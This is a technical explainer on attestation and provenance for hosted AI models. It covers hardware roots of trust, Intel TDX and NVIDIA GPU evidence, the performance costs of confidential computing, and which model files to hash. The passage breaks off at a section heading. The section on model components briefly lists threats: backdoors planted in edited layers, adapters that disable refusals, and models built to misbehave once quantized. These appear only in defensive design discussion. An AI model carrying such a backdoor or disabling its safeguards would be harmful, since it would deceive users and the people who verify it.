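# Remote attestation and provenance records for AI models, tools and data

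## What attestation and provenance records can certify

In remote attestation, a computer sends a distant party signed evidence of the software it has loaded. A provenance record is a signed statement of which files, tools and operators produced a given file. Engineers developed both for ordinary software and now apply them to AI models, their data and the tools they call.

Suppose a customer pays a hosting company for answers from Llama-3.1-405B, a model from Meta with 405 billion weights (the numbers a model learns in training). The company may have run that model, or the 70-billion version, which needs far less hardware, or a quantized copy, which stores the weights as coarser numbers to save memory. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested ways a customer might find out from the text alone. Classifiers scored about 50%, which is chance, at telling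 a model's text from that of its quantized copy. Asking the model did not help much either. Models usually gave their family name correctly, but they gave their size or precision correctly less than 5% of the time, and a hidden instruction could make them give another name. Comparing the answers with those from a local copy of the model did not work either, because the outputs of commercial services never exactly matched local ones over 100 prompts, even with randomness switched off.

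Such substitution probably happens already. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, tested 24 endpoints from three unofficial resellers, and 45.83% failed a fingerprint test, which compares answers to probing questions with those of known models. Two endpoints sold as GPT-5 answered most like GLM-4-9B, a small open model. But a fingerprint match is probabilistic, and Zhang and colleagues treat it as evidence of substitution, not proof. Text-only tests have since improved. *API-TAIL* (TokenRhythm Technologies, 2026) describes one that needs 200 requests and under $0.16 in fees. In 13 of 16 settings, it had at least a 69% chance of catching a provider that swapped one answer in ten, but in one setting it caught nothing. The test also requires a local copy of the advertised model, and it assesses the service as a whole, so it can't show whether a particular answer was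 swapped.

The customer's doubt contains three questions:

- Which model computed the answer: which weights, at what precision, under which standing instructions from the provider?
- Which tools did the model call on the way, such as a search engine or a code interpreter, and what did they return?
- Which data went in? This covers the documents the model read for this answer as well as the data on which the developer trained it.

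The largest providers answer none of these with evidence that an outsider can check. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the documentation of Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and found no vendor that issues a certificate binding an output to its input, its weights and the machine's configuration. Anthropic and Google do sign parts of a model's reasoning, and Google also signs tool calls, but these signatures only let the provider recognise its own material when the customer sends it back. A third party cannot verify them. All four vendors supply citations for retrieved documents, but without cryptographic protection. Some smaller companies, such as Phala and NEAR AI, already sell answers backed by hardware evidence, and OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing a similar service, according to *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026).

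### The building blocks

A cryptographic hash is a short number, often 256 bits long, that a public function computes from a file of any size. Changing one bit of the file gives an unrelated hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash, so a hash can be used to identify a file. A digital signature ties a message to a key. The signer keeps a private key secret and publishes the matching public key, which anyone can use to check that the holder of the private key signed exactly this message, though not that the message is true.

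A checker cannot tell from a public key alone who owns it, so it relies on certificates, which are signed statements that a key belongs to a certain party or device. The chip maker certifies the key inside each chip, usually through intermediate keys. The checker follows this certificate chain upward until it reaches a key that it already stores and trusts. It must also check whether any certificate in the chain has been revoked.

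The chain leads back to the root of trust, the hardware component whose secret key every later check depends on. Internet engineers' common reference on the subject, *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, uses the term for components about which the machine produces no evidence, so someone, in practice the manufacturer, has to vouch for them.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an isolated area for running code and holding data that the machine's operating system and owner cannot read or change through software. The processor encrypts the data and decrypts it only on the chip. In data centres, the TEE is often an entire virtual machine, called a confidential virtual machine, as in Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP.

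A measurement is the hash of code, a model, a dataset or a setting. A machine can measure its software in layers as it starts. Code in read-only memory hashes the bootloader before running it, the bootloader hashes the operating system's kernel, and so on, so that no layer has to measure itself. Later measurements go into a register that software can extend but not overwrite. For each new measurement *m*, the register's value *r* becomes H(*r* ‖ *m*), the hash of the old value joined to the new measurement. Anyone with the full list of measurements can recompute the final value, and a missing or reordered entry produces a different one.

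A verifier interprets a measurement by comparing it with a reference value, the measurement it expects. The verifier can compute this value itself if the software is open source and always compiles to the same bytes. For closed software, it has to get the value from the publisher. As Imamura (2026) points out in *Attestable Audit*, the verifier can then confirm only that something with that hash is running.

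The last piece is the challenge, a fresh random number that the verifier sends so that nobody can pass off old evidence as new.

### The exchange between prover and verifier

A customer who wants to check that a hosting company is running the right software needs evidence from the hardware. The company's own assurance is not enough, because the customer wanted a check on the company's word in the first place. Bursell, the director of the industry consortium for confidential computing, makes this point in the talk *Security for AI with Confidential Computing*. The prover is the party whose machine produces the evidence, and the verifier, who may be the customer or a service the customer trusts, checks it.

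1. The confidential virtual machine starts, and the processor hashes its initial memory. Call this measurement *m*.
2. The software inside loads the model and hashes the weights, which gives *w*.
3. The verifier draws a random challenge *n* and sends it.
4. The software hands H(*w* ‖ *n*) to the processor, which returns the evidence E = Sign(*m*, H(*w* ‖ *n*)), signed with a key that leads back to the root of trust.
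5. The prover sends E, *w* and the certificates for the key.
6. The verifier follows the certificates to the chip maker's key, checks the signature, recomputes H(*w* ‖ *n*) with its own *n*, and compares *m* and *w* with the reference values.

*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a compact form of attestation for models, in which the trusted execution environment (TEE) signs the hash of the weights together with the challenge. Hashing a large model takes time, so the hash is computed once at startup and reused for every answer.

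If a check fails, the verifier has to withhold something, such as the prompt or the payment. The Trusted Computing Group, the industry body that sets standards in this area, points out in *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) that evidence filed in a log nobody reads does nothing for security.

If every check passes, the verifier knows that a genuine chip signed the evidence after the challenge was sent, and that this chip had started the expected software. The evidence about the weights is less direct, because the software hashed them rather than the processor. The verifier accepts the weight hash *w* because it recognises the software measurement *m* and knows what software with that measurement does. A verifier that cannot inspect the software behind *m* has little reason to believe *w*.

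Even with the challenge, two gaps remain. The challenge shows that the signature is recent, but Birkholz and colleagues warn that the machine may have taken the measurements long before, at boot. The exchange also covers only the machine, not any particular answer, so a dishonest provider could keep one machine running the expected code for verifiers and send customers' prompts to another. *AEX* (2026), a proposal for signed receipts on model traffic, notes in its comparison of mechanisms that TEE attestation establishes what measured code is running but covers a particular request only indirectly, unless the application links the two. Applications usually do this by signing the answer inside the same TEE.

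Hardware attestation has low overhead. When Cai and colleagues ran an 8-billion-parameter model on one Nvidia H100, the trusted execution environment (TEE) reduced throughput by less than 3% with 64 simultaneous requests, though by about 15% with a single one. Purely cryptographic proofs of which model answered don't require the customer to trust a chip, but they have much higher overhead. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times for Anthropic's prototype.

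### Why a signed file or a model card does not settle it

Developers can sign the weights they release, and anyone who downloads the file can check that it arrived intact. Customers of a hosted service never receive the file, so they can't check it. The hosting company can display the genuine signature of a 405-billion-parameter model on its website while using a 70-billion-parameter model to answer requests, and the signature will still verify.

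Model cards, in which developers describe a model's training, intended uses and test results, have a different weakness because readers have to trust the developer's own account. The same is true of evaluation reports, which three of the four vendors in Ansari's survey offered, though none signed the results. A signature would show who issued a report, but not whether anyone ran the tests on the model now in service. Similarly, signing each answer with the company's ordinary key shows who sent the text, but not what computed it.

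People in AI governance also use "attestation" for written assurances, which adds to the confusion. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* defines it as technical assurance about properties such as a model's performance or fairness, and companies prepare documents of that kind for regulators. These documents may be accurate, but they are claims made by people and are not backed by a measurement from a chip.

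### A machine's state and an artifact's history

Attestation covers the state of a machine at a given time, while provenance covers the history of an artifact, which is any file that a step takes in or puts out, such as a dataset or a set of weights. The customer needs both because attestation can establish that weights with hash *w* were in memory on Tuesday, but the hash doesn't show who trained the model or on what data. A provenance record can link *w* to a dataset, a training program and an operator, but it cannot show that anyone loaded those weights on Tuesday.

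Provenance records can in turn depend on attestation, because a record is only as trustworthy as its signer and a developer can sign a false one. If the training step ran in a TEE, attestation evidence can back the record. Bursell describes a setup in which the training run yields one certificate covering the data and the training program, the inference software carries that certificate and gets a second one of its own, and a user can then trace an answer back to the original datasets.

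Imamura describes a way to link audit results to a running program without showing the verifier the source code. The same method can take model weights in place of source code. A build program inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) certifies that source code with hash *s*, built under settings with hash *c*, produces a program with measurement *b*. An audit program, also inside a TEE, certifies that the code and settings with those hashes produced certain test results. The verifier then attests the live machine to obtain its measurement *m*, and checks that *m* = *b* and that *s* and *c* match in both certificates. Imamura built a small prototype of the audit half, which runs a security scanner on Python code inside an Intel enclave.

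### Who may cheat, and whom the verifier still trusts

Interference can happen at any stage, from the training data to the delivered answer, and different people have access at each.

| Party | What it could do | What a verifier would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud operator | Start altered software on the machine | The launch measurement differs from the reference value |
| Model provider | Run a smaller or quantized model | The hash of the weights differs from the published one |
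| Model hub (a site that distributes weights) | Hand out an altered file | The file's hash differs from the developer's |
| Reseller or routing service | Send the request to a cheaper model | No valid evidence arrives from the expected software |
| Insider | Edit an answer after the model wrote it | The signature no longer fits, if the TEE signed the answer first |

Routing services belong on the list because they have a motive to swap models in secret. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) gives cost as the reason a service might do so.

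The table omits the chip maker because the scheme depends on trusting it. Cai and colleagues describe a TEE as moving trust from the provider's honesty to the integrity of the hardware manufacturer. Anyone who obtains an attestation key, whether at the factory or from a finished chip, can forge evidence that passes verification until someone revokes the key. The cloud operator is a difficult case because it is one of the parties the scheme is meant to guard against, yet it has physical possession of the machine, which allows attacks that a TEE's software barriers do not stop. The risk is lower if the chip maker and operator are separate companies that would have to collude. The Trusted Computing Group observes that cloud providers increasingly make their own chips, which weakens that safeguard.

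The verifier also trusts the publisher of reference values. If the model provider publishes them, a dishonest provider can list the hash of a bad program as the expected one, and every check will pass. Imamura treats such a provider as the adversary. The remedy is to let public build and audit programs produce the values, but outsiders must be able to inspect those programs. Otherwise, the verifier has to trust whoever publishes the programs' hashes.

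Using a TEE-only provider does not alone guarantee that prompts stay private. In late 2026 a security researcher, HD Moore, planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for anyone who used them. The routing service OpenRouter then disconnected three providers, and Miller reports that one was apparently Phala, which runs only TEEs. A misused secret shows that something leaked along the path, but not where. The TEE may have stayed secure while software around it failed.

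### Used is not the same as good

Attestation and provenance records can show what somebody used, but not whether it was good, safe or lawful. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) describes a funding agency that scores proposals with a language model and keeps the scoring rules secret so that applicants cannot write to them. For each proposal, a trusted execution environment (TEE) signs a bundle that links the submission, the model, the rules and the score. On appeal, an auditor can confirm that the declared model applied the declared rules to the unaltered proposal. The signature would still be valid if the score were biased or foolish.

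A matching hash shows that a developer trained on a particular dataset, but not whether the developer had a legal right to use it.

Attested tests narrow the gap somewhat by tying a hash to a result. But a developer can run many audits and present only the favourable ones, so a certificate shows only that one audit, with specific settings, gave a specific result. Other audits may have failed. Imamura advises those relying on the evidence to prescribe the audits they require, instead of accepting whichever certificates the developer sends.

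## Choosing the hardware and dividing the work with software

A prover needs a chip that can sign measurements. Several kinds are on sale, and they differ in how much of the machine the measurements cover and how much the verifier must still take on trust after checking the signature. Large models run mostly on GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most of a model's arithmetic), but the main processor's evidence does not cover the GPU.

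### Modules, processes and virtual machines

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a small security component, often a separate chip on the motherboard, with a signing key and a set of extend-only registers. It cannot read the computer's memory. The firmware and the operating system send it hashes as they start, and it signs the register values on request.

AICert, a tool from Mithril Security, uses a TPM to tie a model's weights to the code and data used to produce them. The company's *Attestation with Trusted Platform Modules* describes the process. The machine boots from a fixed base image that anyone can audit, and the boot hashes go into the TPM's registers. AICert then downloads the base model and training files, hashes them and records the hashes in register 14. After training, it hashes the new weights, records that hash in register 8 and requests a signed quote from the TPM. AICert's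 library checks the boot values against known ones. The user has to check the input and output hashes by hand because they differ between training runs.

Mithril Security overstates what the resulting certificate shows when it calls it irrefutable proof of a model's origin. A TPM does not isolate anything, so somebody who controls the host could alter the training program in memory after boot, and the registers would still hold the expected values. The cloud provider also vouches for the key that signs the quote. The design therefore suits a verifier who trusts the cloud provider but not the developer who rented the machine. A smaller weakness is that AICert identifies some input files by SHA-1, an old hash function for which researchers produced two different files with the same hash in 2017. A dishonest supplier could prepare such a pair and swap one file for the other.

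Trusted execution environments (TEEs) add the isolation that a TPM lacks. Intel SGX protects a single process, which Intel calls an enclave, and the processor hashes the enclave's initial code and data. Ordinary Linux programs usually need a thin layer inside the enclave to handle their calls to the host. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) ran Llama 2 models in SGX using one such layer, Gramine. Gramine's manifest file lists the program to run, the files it may trust and the source of its decryption keys.

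Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP and Arm CCA protect a whole virtual machine, so a standard Linux system and unmodified AI software can run inside. Chrapek and colleagues found TDX considerably easier to work with than SGX for this reason. But the verifier has to trust the entire operating system in the virtual machine, and the user has to set up disk encryption, which Gramine handles automatically.

| Option | What it measures | What it hides from the host | Whom the verifier trusts |
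|---|---|---|---|
| TPM | The boot sequence, plus any hashes that software adds later | Nothing | Whoever certifies the module's key, the machine's operator and all the software on it |
| Intel SGX | The initial contents of one process | That process | Intel and the code in the process |
| Intel TDX | The initial memory of a virtual machine, plus four run-time registers | The virtual machine | Intel and the virtual machine's whole operating system |
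| AMD SEV-SNP | The initial memory of a virtual machine; no run-time registers | The virtual machine | AMD and the virtual machine's whole operating system |
| Arm CCA | The initial memory of a virtual machine, plus four run-time registers | The virtual machine | The company that built the chip to Arm's design, its firmware and the virtual machine's whole operating system |

Running a model on an NVIDIA GPU narrows the choice to processors with TDX or AMD's SEV, according to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025). Nertney and Mandakolathur recommend SEV-SNP over plain SEV because it also guards against tampering with memory. SGX remains an option for models small enough to run on the processor alone. Running a model without a GPU can also save money. When Chrapek and colleagues compared rental prices for Llama 2 7B, a confidential H100 GPU cost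 up to twice as much per token (a word fragment that the model reads or writes) as a TDX machine when it handled few requests at once. The difference disappeared at 128 simultaneous requests. A verifier of a processor-only service also has one report to check instead of two.

### How Intel TDX produces its evidence

A TDX quote has separate sections for the virtual machine's initial state, what it loaded afterwards, and one value that the software chooses. The TDX module, a component that Intel writes and signs, manages the protected virtual machines and sits between them and the host.

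1. The host asks the TDX module to create a virtual machine and supplies its initial memory, usually just the firmware. The module hashes the contents and their addresses. Once the virtual machine is ready to start, this launch measurement can no longer change.
2. The firmware starts, and each layer of software measures the next. These hashes go into the four run-time registers, which follow the extension rule H(*r* ‖ *m*).
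3. Software in the virtual machine fills a field of 64 bytes, REPORTDATA, with any value it likes. In the exchange between prover and verifier, this is where H(*w* ‖ *n*) goes, the hash that joins the weights to the verifier's challenge.
4. The software asks the TDX module for a report. The report contains the launch measurement, the registers, REPORTDATA and the version of the TDX module. The processor adds a message authentication code (MAC), a checksum that depends on a secret key inside that processor.
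5. The virtual machine passes the report to the quoting enclave, a small Intel program that runs under SGX on the same machine. The enclave has the processor check the MAC, then signs the contents with an attestation key whose certificates lead back to Intel. The signed result is the quote.

The report needs a signature as well as a MAC because only the processor that produced the MAC can check it. A remote verifier does not have the secret key, and Intel could not share that key without letting its holders forge reports. The signature avoids this problem, but verifiers of TDX evidence must then rely on SGX, even if the model never runs in an SGX enclave. Anyone who extracted the quoting enclave's key could sign a false quote for any virtual machine.

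The host carries the quote to the outside world. It can delay or discard the quote, but any alteration breaks the signature.

AMD's process has fewer steps because a separate security processor on the chip signs the SEV-SNP report directly, with a key specific to that chip and its firmware version. SEV-SNP has no run-time registers, so designers who want to record later events often run a software TPM inside the virtual machine. Arm CCA splits its evidence into two signed statements, one about the platform and one about the virtual machine. The platform statement authenticates the key that signs the other. SGX, SEV-SNP and CCA all have a 64-byte field like REPORTDATA.

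### Adding the GPU's report

A GPU has to work on unencrypted data, and the link between it and the processor, PCI Express, runs through hardware that the host controls. NVIDIA introduced a confidential mode with the H100, part of its Hopper generation, but it has published few details. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced the design together by intercepting the driver's traffic with an H100 and comparing what they saw with NVIDIA's patents. By their account, the GPU reaches a trustworthy state as follows:

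1. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique private key into the GPU.
2. At startup, each stage of the firmware loads only if it carries a valid NVIDIA signature.
3. The GPU combines its built-in secret with measurements of its firmware to derive an attestation key. The identity key signs a certificate for the attestation key.
4. The driver in the virtual machine opens a session with the GPU under the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), an industry standard for authenticating devices and exchanging keys. The driver and the GPU agree on a shared secret and derive 44 keys from it, which separate the traffic by engine, direction and purpose.
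5. A verifier in the virtual machine collects five certificates. It replaces the topmost one with its own stored copy, in case a compromised driver supplied a false one, and asks an NVIDIA service about revocations.
6. The GPU sends a signed report with 64 measurement records, and the verifier compares them with the reference values that NVIDIA publishes for that driver and firmware.
7. If everything matches, the user or the attestation software marks the GPU as ready, and it starts to accept work.

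In step 7, the driver does not accept work until attestation software, or the user, sets a "ready" bit, according to the release notes for NVIDIA's trusted computing software (NVIDIA, 2025). The bit therefore records a decision made by software, and the GPU cannot check whether anyone verified its report. In a special developer mode, which opens the GPU's performance counters, the bit is set from the start. Attestation would reveal this mode if someone performed it.

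A remote customer therefore also needs the processor's quote, to confirm that the virtual machine contains software that requires a valid GPU report. The GPU's report shows that a genuine GPU with approved firmware exists, but not which program sends it work. The processor's quote identifies the software that started, but without a valid GPU report, that software could be sending work to a GPU with confidential mode off.

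Two valid reports can mislead a verifier that checks them separately, because a dishonest host could pair a quote from one machine with a report from a GPU in another. The measured software can help prevent this by obtaining the GPU's report through its own SPDM session, checking it and putting its hash into REPORTDATA, so that the processor's signature also covers the GPU's report. Using the same challenge in both reports is not enough, because the host can forward a challenge to any machine.

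NVIDIA's remote verification service takes the GPU report and the processor's measurements as one bundle, according to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*. The industry has yet to solve the general problem of binding separate components so that nobody can relay or substitute them, according to the summary of a conference talk by Nertney and Gilson (2026), who work on attestation at NVIDIA.

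The encrypted link also has gaps. Gu and colleagues found that the driver encrypts the contents of its commands to the GPU's control processor but leaves most of the bookkeeping data readable in shared memory. A hostile host could reorder, repeat or drop commands by changing the pointers in that data. When they scanned the H100's control registers from the host, confidential mode hid nearly all of them, but 1,042 still returned values, and NVIDIA has not documented what most registers do. These gaps don't let the host read a prompt directly, but they do mean that the verifier relies on closed firmware that outsiders only partly understand.

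### Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin

NVIDIA's three generations of confidential-computing GPUs differ most in how they handle traffic between GPUs. A large model does not fit on one GPU, so several GPUs share the work and exchange intermediate results over NVIDIA's NVLink connection.

| | Hopper | Blackwell (B200, B300) | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU memory | Not encrypted | No encryption listed by NVIDIA | "Protected", with no mention of encryption |
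| NVLink traffic | Not encrypted | Encrypted | Inside the protected domain |
| Largest protected unit | 8 GPUs in one virtual machine | 8 GPUs in one virtual machine | A rack of 72 GPUs and 36 processors |

Hopper's multi-GPU mode assigns all eight GPUs and the four switches between them to one virtual machine. That keeps other customers off the links, but somebody with physical access to the links could read or alter the traffic. Blackwell encrypts that traffic in its eight-GPU mode, which Nertney and Mandakolathur described in August 2025, when NVIDIA's release notes listed support for only one Blackwell GPU per virtual machine. The eight-GPU mode is now available, and the benchmark below uses it.

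Sources disagree about whether Blackwell data-centre GPUs encrypt their high-bandwidth memory, which sits in the same package as the GPU. Hopper GPUs do not encrypt this memory, but Chrapek and colleagues write that Blackwell's B100 does. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, state in their introduction that data stays encrypted in GPU memory, yet their list of the boundaries that confidential mode encrypts omits GPU memory. NVIDIA's documents support the view that the memory is unencrypted. The white paper by Nertney and Mandakolathur presents NVLink encryption as Blackwell's addition for multi-GPU systems and does not mention encrypted high-bandwidth memory. NVIDIA's release notes list memory encryption for one Blackwell product, the RTX PRO 6000, whose memory chips are outside the GPU package, but not for the B200. A buyer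 should assume that the B200's memory is unencrypted unless NVIDIA confirms otherwise in writing.

The GPU blocks outside access to its protected memory region, so the host cannot access it even though it is unencrypted. Encryption would help against an attacker who taps the memory physically, but NVIDIA excludes sophisticated physical attacks from the threats confidential mode is meant to stop.

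Vera Rubin, the newest generation, extends protection from a single server to a whole rack. NVIDIA describes one security domain across 72 GPUs, 36 Vera processors and the links between them. It also offers "confidential bare metal", in which a model's owner controls dedicated machines directly while the infrastructure provider stays outside the trusted boundary. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* reports that NVIDIA attributes the rack-wide protection to the Vera processor's confidential computing feature.

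In a Hopper or Blackwell server with an Intel or AMD processor, the attestation evidence depends on two companies, and a forger would need to defeat both. In a Vera Rubin rack, NVIDIA makes both the processor and the GPU, so the verifier has fewer companies to trust, but a failure at NVIDIA could compromise all of the evidence. The verifier also has far more to check. Nertney and Gilson treat it as a separate challenge to attest dozens of GPUs, processors and switches as a single trusted system.

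### What the hardware leaves to software

All of these chips treat a file of model weights like any other data that arrives after launch, such as a photograph. The hardware supplies a key, isolation, a launch measurement and a small field, and software has to do everything specific to AI.

| Task | Hardware's part | Software's part |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Holds the signing key | Collects the certificates and checks for revocations |
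| Isolation | Keeps the host out of protected memory | Encrypts disks and network traffic |
| Startup | Hashes the initial memory | Starts from an image whose hash the verifier can predict |
| Later events | Extends a run-time register, where there is one | Decides what to hash and sends the hash |
| Model and data | None | Hashes the weights, datasets and settings |
| User field | Signs 64 bytes without interpreting them | Chooses a value that commits to the model, the data and the challenge |
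| GPU | Signs a report on its firmware and configuration | Checks the report, ties it to the processor's quote and marks the GPU as ready |

Sixty-four bytes is enough because a hash can stand for any amount of material. Suppose *w* is the hash of the weights, *d* the hash of a list of datasets, *g* the hash of the GPU's report and *n* the verifier's challenge. The software can then set

REPORTDATA = H(*w* ‖ *d* ‖ *g* ‖ *n*)

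and send *w*, *d*, the GPU's report and the quote together. The verifier hashes the report to get *g*, recomputes the value with its own *n*, and compares. A 512-bit hash fills the field exactly.

The verifier accepts these signed values only because it recognises the software that supplied them, as with the weight hash in the basic exchange. For example, AICert's figure for the amount of computing used in training comes from the training library's own count, so the TPM's signature adds no assurance that the library counted correctly.

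Designers must also decide whether to put a hash in REPORTDATA or in a run-time register. REPORTDATA can hold a new challenge each time, but any program in the virtual machine with permission to request a report can choose its contents. Register entries can be added but not removed, so if the software records the hash of the weights there before it accepts its first request, an attacker who breaks in later cannot erase it. With TDX or Arm CCA, a design can use both, with the hash of the weights in a register and the challenge in the report's user field. On SEV-SNP, the register has to come from a software TPM, which adds to the code the verifier must trust.

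### What confidential mode costs in speed

The most detailed measurements so far come from Asad and Grunseid of the company Confidential.ai. They ran the same work with protection on and off, on a server with eight B200 GPUs and an Intel processor with TDX. The table shows their results alongside NVIDIA's own for the B300 and those of Chrapek and colleagues for the H100 and Intel processors. It also includes a test from *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025), in which an H100 repeatedly switched between models.

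| Hardware | Model and workload | Slowdown | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × B200 | MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion weights), 32 requests at once, 1,024 tokens in and 2,048 out | About 3% | Asad and Grunseid |
| 4 × B200 | The same | 1.5% | Asad and Grunseid |
| 8 × B200 | The same model, but 256 tokens out | 14.4% | Asad and Grunseid |
| 1 × B200 | Qwen3-8B on standard software, 16 to 64 requests | 34–39% | Asad and Grunseid |
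| 1 × B200 | Qwen2.5-72B on patched software, 1 to 32 requests | Under 1% | Asad and Grunseid |
| 8 × B200 | Training a model with 41 billion weights | Steps 13% longer | Asad and Grunseid |
| B300 server | Qwen3.5-397B on patched software, 4 to 256 requests | 1.0–7.5% | NVIDIA |
| 1 × H100 | Llama 2 7B, various loads | 4.4–7.5% | Chrapek and colleagues |
| 1 × H100 | Three models of 7 to 8 billion weights, loaded in turn | 31–41% | Martínez Ibarra and colleagues |
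| Intel processor, TDX | Llama 2 7B, 1,024 tokens in and 128 out | 5.5–10.7% | Chrapek and colleagues |
| Intel processor, SGX | The same | 4.8–6.2% | Chrapek and colleagues |

NVIDIA advertises "up to" 98% of normal inference speed. Its own results reach 98% in only two of 14 settings, and the average loss across all 14 is just under 4%. That average is close to what Asad and Grunseid measured for long answers, so NVIDIA's results are credible, but the advertised figure comes from the favourable end of them. Neither NVIDIA's figures nor the low losses Asad and Grunseid measured apply to a server with standard software. The single-GPU losses of more than a third came from the version of SGLang, a popular program for serving models, that was the standard download at the time.

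Confidential mode hardly slows the arithmetic inside the GPU. The slowdown comes from communication, starting with the commands the processor sends. Asad and Grunseid found that confidential mode raises the overhead of each command from about 3.5 to 15.7 microseconds. Producing one token for each waiting request can take nearly 200 commands. In a test program with 181 commands per step, protection made each step 2.4 times as long. When they recorded the whole step in advance, so the processor could start it with a single command, protection added only 4% to the step's time.

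Copying results back from the GPU causes the other large loss on a single GPU. Normally, the processor collects each new token while the GPU computes the next one. Confidential mode forces the GPU to wait for the copy. The patched software moves the copying to a separate worker, which restores the overlap.

Patches cannot remove the slowdown from encrypting NVLink. Encryption slows joint operations between GPUs by about 10%, and the GPUs exchange the most data while they read the prompt. A long answer spreads that delay over more tokens, which explains why the throughput loss for MiniMax-M2.7 falls steeply between 256 and 2,048 tokens of output. With four GPUs instead of eight, the loss halved and the model kept 94% of its throughput. Training slows down more than most inference because the GPUs exchange data constantly. The penalty for the 41-billion-weight model rose to 24% when numbers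 were stored in an 8-bit format.

Loading a model is much slower too, since every byte has to cross the encrypted link from the processor. The delay hardly matters to a service that keeps one model in memory, but it is a serious problem for one that rotates models, as the H100 test shows. Martínez Ibarra and colleagues met a 40-second deadline for 50% of requests with protection and 70% without. Future processors and GPUs should be able to encrypt the link directly, without passing data through shared memory, but Gu and colleagues report that NVIDIA's drivers did not yet support this in early 2026.

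Confidential computing slows larger deployments more. Spreading Llama 2 over two processors raised TDX's overhead to between 12% and 24%, and SGX's to as much as 230%, because neither places data properly in the memory nearest to each processor. Confidential mode on Hopper and Blackwell also blocks the direct path between a GPU and the network card. Chrapek and colleagues cite a rate of 3 gigabytes per second between confidential H100 machines, compared with 40 without protection. A model that fits in one eight-GPU server can therefore run confidentially with little slowdown, but a training run across hundreds of servers is slowed by an amount that none of these benchmarks measured.

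Operators also lose some visibility. NVIDIA disables the GPU's performance counters in confidential mode because an attacker could use them to infer what the GPU is doing, so engineers have to diagnose slow services from the CPU side.

Attestation usually happens once, at startup, and adds no delay to individual requests. Asad and Grunseid did not time attestation or the launch of the virtual machine, but their transfer tests give a lower bound for a cold start. At about 10 gigabytes per second, filling the 183 gigabytes of usable memory on one B200 takes at least 18 seconds, not counting the time to hash the weights.

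## Measuring models and datasets

A chip signs whatever hash the software gives it, so whoever designs a check must decide which files count as "the model" or "the dataset". If they leave a file out, somebody can change it and the evidence will still pass verification.

### What a model's identity includes

Weights make up nearly all of a model's bytes, but they need several smaller files to work. The tokenizer cuts text into tokens, gives each token a number, and turns the model's output numbers back into text. The architecture file describes the layers that the weights belong to. An adapter is a small set of extra weights, trained separately and attached to a finished model to change its behaviour. Google (2025) points out that nobody can usefully inspect a model's weights, and that some models also come with arbitrary code. A verifier is therefore unlikely to notice a change to a component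 it has no hash for.

| Component | What it determines | What could go unnoticed without a hash |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | What the model learned | Somebody substitutes another model, or edits a few layers to plant a backdoor |
| Tokenizer | How text becomes numbers and numbers become text | Somebody alters the decoding so that the number for "approve" prints as "reject" |
| Architecture | The type, number and order of the layers | Somebody runs the same weights with a different function between the layers |
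| Adapters | Changes to a finished model's behaviour | An adapter stops the model refusing dangerous requests, while the base weights still match |
| Quantization settings | The precision of the numbers in use | The provider loads the published file, then converts it to 4-bit numbers in memory |
| Configuration | In training, the learning rate, number of passes and random seed; in use, the standing instructions and degree of randomness | The developer trains for one pass and reports three, or the provider changes the instructions |
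| Accompanying code | How the software loads and runs the model | The code alters certain answers |

The simplest remedy is to treat all the files as one unit. OpenSSF, an industry foundation for open-source software security, publishes a signing format that lists every file in a bundle with its hash. One signature covers the whole list, which can include weights, configuration files, tokenizers and datasets. NVIDIA signs the models in its NGC catalogue this way. In an attestation, the software can hash such a list and use the result in place of the weight hash *w*, so the verifier needs only one reference value for the model.

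A publisher's list cannot cover what an operator does after downloading the bundle, such as attaching an adapter, quantizing the weights while loading them, or adding standing instructions. The software inside the TEE has to record these choices.

Quantization needs particular care because it produces new weights with a new hash. Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, proposed a record for this step containing the hashes of the original and quantized weights, the method, the hash of the conversion tool, and the rounding error in each layer. An unusually large error might reveal tampering during the conversion. It would not reveal another attack Sharif lists, in which somebody prepares a model to behave well at full precision but badly once quantized, because the conversion itself would be done correctly. Safety tests on the original weights therefore don't establish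 how the quantized model behaves. The proposal also identifies a model by its weights and lacks a field for the tokenizer's hash. It is one person's draft, which expired in October 2026 without becoming a standard.

A hash depends on a file's exact bytes, so saving the same weights in a different file format changes the hash even though the model works exactly as before. The publisher and prover therefore have to agree on the exact files to hash, or on a fixed order in which to hash the weights.

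Hashing each layer separately can also help. Fine-tuning, which continues a finished model's training on a smaller dataset, often changes only some layers, and separate hashes let a verifier confirm that the others stayed the same. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) computes such hashes on the GPU. On a CPU, hashing GPT2-XL, which has 1.6 billion weights, took up to 26 seconds. Sentry's fastest GPU design was mostly 11 to 269 times as fast. The gain was smallest for SHA-256, a common hash function for which modern CPUs have special instructions. Sentry assumes that the machine doing the hashing can be trusted, so it suits a customer checking a download. To convince a remote verifier, it would have to run inside a TEE.

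### Laminator, where the method began

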